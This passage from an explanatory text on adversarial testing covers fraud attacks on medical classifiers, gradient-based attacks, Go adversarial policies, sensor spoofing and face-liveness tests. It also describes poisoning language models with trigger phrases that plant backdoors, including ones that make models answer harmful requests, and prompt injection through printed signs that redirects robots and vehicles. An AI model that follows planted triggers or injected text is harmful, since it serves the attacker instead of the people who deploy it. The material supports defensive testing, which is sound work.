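*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can help find shortcuts people can't see. It compares which regions of the image matter most to three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict an attribute such as sex. If the network under test relies on the same regions as the attribute predictor, and the balanced network doesn't, those regions may contain a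 shortcut. Nobody has to mark the shortcut on the images, but someone must have suspected the attribute and recorded it for each patient.

The methods in the table that require no knowledge of the shortcut did little against the faint noise, the artificial mark most like a scanner trace. The best available protection against a shortcut that nobody suspects is still to test at sites where it is likely to be absent. A retrained model also needs new external tests on new cases, since removing one shortcut may lead the network to rely on another.

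## Testing against deliberately altered inputs and training data

Testing a model at a new hospital shows how it handles cases that nobody has tampered with. Before testing how it handles tampering, the deployer needs to specify what an attacker knows and can change (a threat model), because a classifier that resists one attacker may fail against another with more knowledge or control.

### Who would want to fool a mole classifier?

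In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier labels it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In their scenario, a clinic makes harmless moles look malignant so that it will be paid to remove them.

Clinics already shape what they send to insurers. Some "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than they provided. Other cases are less clear. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues cite advice from the Endocrine Society, a medical association, not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. The society suggested listing the syndrome's component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure. The codes on such a bill are all true, but the doctor has still chosen the input to get the desired output.

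A mole classifier could face several attackers, for example:

| Attacker | Possible gain | Likely knowledge of the classifier | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic that removes moles | Payment for unnecessary operations | Its answers, and perhaps its general design | The photograph, the camera angle, or whose mole it shows |
| An insurer that runs the classifier | Fewer operations to pay for | Everything, including the parameters | Any image after it arrives |
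| A company testing a skin drug | A better trial result | Its general design | Photographs taken after treatment |
| A supplier of training images | Control over later diagnoses | Perhaps nothing about the finished model | Training images and their labels |

An attack's success depends heavily on whether the attacker has a copy of the model and whether the change has to be invisible. In their 2018 experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also attacked a melanoma classifier that was right on 87.6% of unaltered photographs. The kind of invisible change that had defeated their X-ray network cut the melanoma classifier's accuracy to 0% when they had a copy of it and to 37.9% when they didn't. When they instead pasted a conspicuous, specially computed patch onto each photograph, accuracy fell to 1.4%, even without a copy. Patches cut from real photographs only lowered it to 67.5%.

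A deployer who tested only invisible changes would therefore have overestimated the protection from keeping the network secret.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one. The score then rises by

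$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, their sizes add up to 500. Changing every pixel by 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white, can move the score by 5. In a common type of classifier, that is enough to raise the predicted probability of disease from 8% to 92%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. With 10,000 pixels and weights that are all 0.05 in size, random changes of 0.01 typically move the score by only $0.01 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$, a hundredth as much as an attack of the same size. The difference grows with the number of pixels. Good results on noisy images are therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack.

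A neural network consists largely of linear steps, and although it is not linear overall, it often behaves almost like a linear score over short distances. Finlayson and colleagues describe this as the generally accepted explanation for adversarial examples. Replacing the network with a simpler model doesn't remove the problem, since researchers have also fooled logistic regression and essentially every other type of machine learning model they have studied.

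### Searching for the worst change

For a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, the attacker wants the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Testers have no practical way to solve this maximization exactly for a large network, so they take small repeated steps, as in the attack on the X-ray network. They choose the direction of each step using the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. They recalculate the gradient after every step because the network is only roughly linear, so the best direction may have changed. If a step changes a pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ in total, they reduce the change to $\varepsilon$.

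Developers can use the same search to train a more resistant network. Adversarial training chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss after an attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training attacks each training image, then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that developers commonly take ten attack steps per image, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

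### Why a failed attack proves little

The search does not necessarily find the most harmful change. If it finds no change that causes an error, there may be none within the limit, or the search may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a network seem more robust than it is.

Some defences make attacks fail without removing the network's errors. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker cannot use it to choose which pixels to change. But the network still makes the same mistakes on the rounded images, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, or by attacking a substitute network.

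In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined a series of promising defences that relied on hiding gradients in similar ways and, according to Finlayson and colleagues, quickly broke them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such defences, describes a longer cycle in which researchers propose a defence against a known attack, others find a new attack that beats it, and the process repeats.

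Testers therefore need to know how the defence works and design attacks to defeat it. If a system uses a detector to reject suspicious images, for instance, the testers should look for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector at once.

Test results also depend on the attacker's skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems break such defences on their own. One practice defence kept 83.8% accuracy against one attacker but only 0.7% against another, so a deployer who tested against only the first would have greatly overestimated how robust the defence was.

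Testers can check whether an attack works by raising the limit on how much it may change each picture until it could replace the whole picture. Accuracy should then fall to the level of guessing or below. If accuracy stays high, the attack isn't working, and its results at smaller limits can't be used to judge the model.

### Robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy

The best-known public comparison is RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every model. Its maintainers accept that no standard test can include adaptive attacks, which testers must design separately for each defence. They invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and aim to list the best available estimate of each model's accuracy under attack.

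*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

| Images, and the largest change allowed to any pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
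|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels out of 255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest of these models date from 2024. The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard misclassifies nearly four in ten pictures under attack, and it makes more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary model. Part of this second gap arises because the best ordinary models use different architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary versions of the same architecture, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

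Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attack always defeats the ordinary ImageNet model and every error does equal harm. If a share $q$ of the inputs come from an attacker, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

$$62.1\,q > 12.2\,(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is more than about 16%. Few systems face that many attacks. But if an error that an attacker causes does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model is better once about 1% of inputs are attacks. In medicine, the extra errors on unaltered images also fall on patients who have nothing to do with the fraud. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical conundrum and recommend making the trade-off explicit.

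### Would larger models close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 images, varying the size of the network and the amount and quality of artificial training images. They used the results to predict how more computing power would affect robust accuracy, the share of deliberately altered images classified correctly. Their best network reached 73.7%, about three points above the previous record, but they predicted that accuracy would rise slowly from there and level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

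Some of the remaining errors came from flawed test pictures. Three members of the team often misclassified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. The team judged that 727 of these pictures no longer clearly showed the object in the label. Without those 727, the network's accuracy was still only 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. That estimate assumes that people would have correctly classified every picture the network got right, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people.

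The prediction applies to the training methods of 2024, and better methods could change it. The leaderboard's best result on this test has since risen only to 75.3%.

Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training was needed to reduce one attack's success rate to 10%. The smallest model needed about 0.3% of the computing power used in its original training, and the largest needed about 0.03%. Defending larger models therefore took more computing power in absolute terms, but less relative to their original training.

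A success rate of 10% may still be too high. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 20 has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The experiment tested a particular attack at a particular strength, so it doesn't show how well the models would resist a new attack.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is good for studying new attacks because programs play it far better than people and an opponent can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained opponents by playing them repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to its parameters.

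The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second opponent, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured the ring because KataGo failed to detect the threat in time. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million steps of lookahead per move.

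Amateur players could beat these opponents at Go. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's excellent average play had not revealed this weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring trap to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and separately built a Go program with a different type of neural network, called a vision transformer. In each case they trained new opponents against the defended program. These are the results with 65,536 steps of lookahead per move:

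| Defence | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the trap to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used to build them. After the nine rounds, for example, the program reliably beat all the opponents it had trained against. But new opponents found variations on the ring trap that people would easily have recognised. One, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the program, won 81% of its games against it at 512 steps of lookahead, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. The defence had therefore made attacks harder but still possible.

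Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, and that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. For a deployer, the important test is to have someone develop a new attack against the finished system. The result should include the time, computing power and access the attacker needed, since a defence that makes fraud cost more than it earns may be good enough.

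### Do attackers need invisible changes?

In 2018, Justin Gilmer, who led the sphere experiment, and other colleagues objected that real attackers rarely need changes that nobody can see. The Go opponents made visible moves. A clinic that wants to be paid for removing a healthy mole can submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma instead of computing an altered image.

Finlayson and colleagues expect clinics that commit fraud to generally start by swapping photographs. If insurers began checking that each photograph came from the right patient, some clinics might then turn to making invisible changes to the photographs. As of 2019, nobody had found such sophisticated attacks in health care.

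The objection is right about what most attackers will try first, so high accuracy on slightly altered images doesn't make a system secure. However, invisible changes become useful to an attacker when somebody checks the images. Skin photographs, retinal scans and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. A slightly altered image would pass this check, and would be especially hard to catch if the attacker chose a borderline case on which doctors disagree.

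A system that fails the test with tiny changes will also fail against a less restricted attacker, because anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. Passing the test does not show that the system can withstand larger changes.

Testers should start with the easiest methods in the threat model, such as swapping patients, rotating a photograph or rewording a medical note, and then move on to computed changes. Some protection can come from outside the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a camera or scanner could store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that an investigator could tell whether anyone had altered the file later. The fingerprint would not reveal a false object in front of the lens. Detecting one requires tests of the camera and its surroundings.

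### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

An attacker who can't alter the inputs may be able to alter the training data. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from web pages that anyone can write or edit. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make poisoning impractical as training sets grew.

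Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

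The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, or about one word or word fragment in 620,000. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this hardly weakened the attack.

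Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm, but the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they planted other behaviours, including a switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, so that when the trigger was present, models answered harmful requests they would normally refuse. In all these cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their percentage of the training data.

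Ordinary tests are very unlikely to reveal such a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. The poisoned fine-tuned models did about as well as clean models on standard tests, and usually behaved normally even when given a phrase that resembled the trigger.

The experiments don't show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model in use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive later safety training. More complicated behaviours might also need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. The largest model they poisoned was much smaller than today's leading ones.

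Hospitals and other deployers have more control over fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can do more direct harm. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that tampering with a model's instructions or fine-tuning data could make it give dangerous advice. The altered models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. They could also give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, which makes the errors harder for non-specialists to spot.

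A deployer should limit the number, not only the percentage, of training examples that any untrusted source can contribute. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack barely changed. A 1% limit on data from outside contractors would have allowed 10 of their examples in the smaller dataset and 1,000 in the larger.

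## Testing against spoofed sensors, faked identities and planted text

An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel the network receives, while someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control. Printing alters the sticker's colours, and a car's camera sees it from a changing distance and angle, in varying light. The car may also compare many frames before it acts, and its radar or laser readings may conflict with the camera's. An attack that works on a photograph can therefore fail on the road. But a physical attacker doesn't need access to the car's computers, and one altered sign can affect every car that passes.

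Testers have to run these attacks against the complete system, because results for the network alone can be far too high or far too low.

### Stop signs and commercial cars

The best-known physical attack, a set of stop-sign stickers from 2018, was demonstrated on research models, not on a commercial car. The attack in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) consistently misled the sign reader of a commercial car in real driving, but results for one car may not apply to others.

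Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a camera, including the 2018 stickers. An outsider would not have a copy of a car's own network, so they computed the patterns on two public networks. They then drove four cars towards altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign to the driver. They did not say which four cars they used, but all were from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

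| Car and sign | Attack combinations tried | Combinations that worked | Does the car keep a sign in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and one of them used the 2018 method. The other 28 failed every time. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacker had no copy of, compared with 6.7% here.

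This is good evidence that published attacks do not work on most cars as they stand. It is weaker evidence about any particular combination, because three failures in a row would happen 5% of the time even if the attack worked on 63% of approaches. The test conditions were also narrow, since every test was run at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on a sunny afternoon.

### What a car's memory does to an attack

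Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign.

Suppose a car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works on each with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the car keeps any sign it detects in memory, hiding a real sign requires the attack to work every time, but a fake sign has to work only once:

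$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the system has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance succeeds on only 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that fools the camera just 10% of the time succeeds on 65%. These figures assume that detections are independent. In practice, a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, but repeated chances still make it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

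However, memory cannot explain all the results on the road. Car 1 has no memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, while both successful attacks were on a car that has it. Another likely reason the attacks failed is that patterns computed on public networks did not transfer to the cars' own networks. An attacker who obtained a car's network might do better. The road tests also covered only attacks that hide signs, so they do not measure how well these cars resist attacks that use fake signs, which memory makes easier.

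### Hiding a pedestrian from a laser sensor

Many driverless cars use lidar, a sensor that measures distances by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker can fire a stronger laser at the sensor to overwrite its measurements, hiding a real object or creating a false one. Earlier researchers had done this only at short range, against stationary or slow-moving sensors.

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented tests at driving speed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. On a private road, they placed a spoofing device two metres from the driving lane and a pedestrian ten metres from the device, also beside the lane. The device used an infrared camera to find an approaching car's lidar and a motor to keep its lasers aimed at the lidar from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h while software tried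 to detect the pedestrian from the lidar data.

They tested two lidars at that speed, each with a different attack and detection program. The Hesai lidar has "pulse fingerprinting", which checks the spacing of returning pulses to reject those from other devices. The table shows how often each program missed the pedestrian.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked at 60 km/h | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked at 60 km/h | Hesai AT128, no attack |
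|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

At 60 km/h a car needs about 20 metres to brake, plus about 17 metres for each second of reaction time. With the Livox sensor, the attack hid the pedestrian until it was too late to stop.

The Hesai results show why testers need a baseline without an attack. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack had a 50% success rate, but the software missed the pedestrian just as often when nobody was attacking, so the main problem at that range was poor detection. The attack clearly worked at longer distances.

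To find out whether a missed object leads to a crash, Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source program. The vehicle drove into an inflatable model of a car, although it had stopped seven metres away when it was not under attack. In a separate test they created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it for as long as the attack continued. They ran the crash test at only 5 km/h, to avoid damaging the facilities, and the false-wall test at 15 km/h, the fastest they could manage on that road. These experiments therefore don't show that a self-driving vehicle would crash at 60 km/h, although the detection results make it plausible for one that relies on lidar in the same way.

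Other sensors could prevent a crash when an attacker hides an object from a car's lidar. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, this attack leads to a collision when it is continuous, the object is close, and the car gives the lidar more weight than its other sensors. Testing the car with its cameras or radar switched off would not show whether those sensors help prevent a crash.

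Vehicles can also use lidar to locate themselves on a map, and attackers can target this process. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an attack that made a moving robot miscalculate its position. A car usually has less than a metre between its side and the lane markings, so even a small position error can be dangerous.

All these attacks on signs and lidar were research demonstrations, which show what is possible under the stated conditions but don't measure how often criminals attempt such attacks on public roads. Sato and colleagues' equipment is expensive, and someone who only wants to damage a car can throw a rock at it, but the researchers suggest that an attacker might want to destroy confidence in driverless cars. They see no major technical obstacle to using the equipment on public roads, though robotaxi companies may have defences of their own.

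### Masks, replays and injected deepfakes

Fraud gives attackers a more obvious motive. Banks and government agencies let people prove who they are remotely by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Software then checks that the document is genuine, that the two faces match, and that the selfie shows a live person.

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows something false to a working camera, such as a printed photograph of the victim, a video replayed on a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds a recording or a deepfake (a realistic video made with AI) directly into the software. A liveness check that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss an injection attack, because the injected video contains neither.

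One defence against injection is to require a response the attacker could not have recorded in advance. The software might flash coloured lights on the face in a random order, or ask the user to say an unexpected phrase. This makes an attack harder, but someone who can generate deepfakes fast enough could still produce the right response.

FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry certification scheme, require a laboratory to present fakes to the camera and count how many succeed. For injection attacks, the vendor only has to describe its protections, and the laboratory checks the description. A certificate under these rules therefore contains no measured result for injected deepfakes, and a deployer worried about them has to commission a separate test.

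### Attacks accepted and genuine users refused

Testers report two error rates for liveness checks. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it wrongly classifies as attackers. A stricter threshold lowers APCER but raises BPCER.

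Testers usually measure the false-match rate for ordinary face recognition when nobody is trying to deceive the system. A rate of one in 10,000 therefore does not indicate how the system will respond to a mask.

Suppose a system handles a million checks a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. If it accepts 2% of attacks and refuses 1% of genuine users, it lets 20 attacks through and turns away 9,990 genuine users. It also stops 980 attacks, so only about one in eleven refusals involves an attacker. Staff who review the refusals will mostly see genuine users and may get used to approving them.

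The US Department of Homeland Security recently tested 18 liveness systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. The test targeted impostors who use photographs, displays and face masks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. Six systems were active, meaning they ask the user to do something, and 12 were passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems met the department's limit for accepted attacks, but only one passive system did. The table applies the rates of three of the better systems to the same million checks.

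| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Successful frauds a day | Genuine people refused a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 17 | Under 5,000 |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | About 48,000 |
| An unnamed active system | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 60,000 |

The unnamed system stopped every attack in the test, but at this scale it would turn away about 60,000 honest people a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them next. A bank customer might only have to visit a branch, but a benefit claimant could go without money.

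These projections assume that criminals use the same mix of attacks as the testers, but in practice criminals will look for the attack that works best. Suppose a system blocks nine types of attack completely but accepts 20% of attacks with one kind of mask. If testers use all ten types equally, the average success rate is 2%. Once criminals discover the mask and use nothing else, 200 of their 1,000 daily attempts will succeed instead of 20. The highest success rate for any single type is therefore more useful than the average.

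An attacker might also use their own face with a forged document that carries their own photograph. The selfie is live and the faces match, so only the document check can catch the fraud. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that in the department's tests of document checks, one system refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of false ones. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of false ones. A deployer who tested only the face check would miss this weakness.

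### How a written sign can become a command

Robots and vehicles increasingly use vision-language models, which take in images and text together, to decide what to do. Because these models can read, an attacker can try to influence them with ordinary writing. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker puts text into material the model will process, and the model treats it as an instruction.

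In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is hard to prevent by comparing it with an older attack on databases. Poorly written websites once let visitors type database commands into a form. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database could never run the text as a command.

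A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's document as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. In a vision-language model, the image enters the same internal representation as the text. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train the model to give them less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate the risk completely.

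### Robots and vehicles misled by signs

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested printed signs against a small robotic car. Another vehicle was blocking the car's path, so the correct output was a command to stop. The researchers photographed the scene with the car's camera, varying the lighting and positions, and counted how often a model told the car to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
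|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation cited the sign as a reason to go ahead even though it had just mentioned a possible collision. In a flight simulator, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris when there was no sign, but adding a sign diverted it to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

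Burbano and colleagues searched for signs whose wording and colours worked across several views of a scene, since an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. On still images from the drone task, signs designed for one image succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones. A sign designed for several images succeeded 73% of the time on those and 71% on new ones. The searches assumed the attacker could query the model and knew its instructions, so a system that keeps both private may be somewhat harder to attack.

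In *Extended to Reality* (2026), researchers wrote text on real objects such as a whiteboard and placed them in an office, in a home and on a suburban street. Across 216 images, the text misled GPT-4o-mini 55.8% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 52.3% of the time. The attack was least effective outdoors, probably because the light was uncontrolled and the scenes were more complicated.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, studied a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets. They placed one of 20 printed notes on the table, photographed the scene and asked a model to plan the arm's next action, but the arm never moved. The notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, whereas a harmless note never produced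 it.

These averages depend heavily on which notes the researchers chose. Notes that claimed official authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had worded the task, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked on any model. Stating the sorting rule explicitly made both models more vulnerable overall, because some notes could then replace the rule. Each model's 1,800 trials with these notes also provide less evidence than 1,800 independent trials would, because they repeated 180 combinations ten times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical each time.

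The models' explanations help to show where they differ. Nearly every successful attack came with an explanation that mentioned the note, so the success rate is approximately

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{mention}).$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned it more often, in 52.1% of trials, but followed it in only 56.4% of those. For Qwen the figures were 24.2% and 20.7%. A model that rarely mentions notes may seem safe but follow them more often if someone makes them more noticeable.

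Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model to check its plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model receives the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly and did not affect the sorting task, but a robot that handles medicines has to read their labels. Burbano and colleagues similarly point out that driverless cars may need to obey a handwritten sign from someone directing traffic. The attackers also didn't adapt their notes to the defences, and the Go experiments showed that a defence that stops existing attacks may fail against new ones.

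The models in these studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, and their rates differ too widely to predict how a new model would respond to a planted sign.

### Writing a spoofing test plan

**Attack types.** The plan should begin with the threat model and list every type of fake that a plausible attacker could make. The FIDO Alliance requires 14 types, six simple and eight more difficult, and the laboratory must tailor four of the difficult ones to the technology under test. The deployer should add attacks that bypass the sensor and, if the system can read text, attacks that use planted text. Testers must also confirm that each fake is good enough, for example by trying it on a similar system with no spoofing detection, because a badly made mask could make a weak system look secure.

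FIDO's laboratories make one fake of each type for each of 15 people and try each fake ten times, giving 150 attempts per type. If none succeeds, the acceptance rate is below about 2% by the earlier formula. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts without a success. Attempts with the same fake are not independent, so testing more fakes provides more information than repeating attempts with one.

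Tests also need enough genuine presentations to measure how often the system refuses real users. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) describes a laboratory test that alternated one genuine presentation with three fakes, up to 50 genuine presentations and 150 attacks per type, or until eight hours had passed. Even if the system accepted all 50 genuine presentations, it could refuse up to about 6% of real users. Showing a refusal rate below 1% would take about 300 genuine presentations without a refusal, and testers should check the rate separately for each important group.

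The test has to cover the distances, angles, lighting, weather and speeds in the operating domain, with every sensor running. Testers also need to run each condition without an attack for comparison. They should record what the whole system did, such as whether the car stopped, as well as what the network detected in each frame.

**Pass mark.** For remote face checks, FIDO allows at most 10 successes in 150 attempts for any one type of fake, which is just under 7%, and at most 4% across all types. If attempts are independent, a system that accepts 10% of one type of fake still has about an 11% chance of passing the test for that type. FIDO also lets a user make up to five attempts. At 7% per attempt, an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed 30% of the time. The deployer should set the pass mark based on how many successful attacks the use can tolerate and how many attempts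 each attacker will get.

The deployer should repeat the test whenever the model, camera, threshold or instructions change, and whenever someone publishes or uses a new type of attack. FIDO's laboratories tell the vendor well in advance which fakes they will use and how they make them, so the vendor can prepare for them. Criminals won't give that notice, so the deployer should also have a separate team devise new attacks for each retest and keep them secret from the vendor.

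## Proving that small changes cannot alter the output

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate can show that a network is robust, because it is a mathematical proof that covers every change within a stated limit, including changes no tester has thought of.

### What a certificate covers

For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the usual certificate states that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

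A certificate applies to one input, so certifying 10,000 test images takes 10,000 proofs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under attack.

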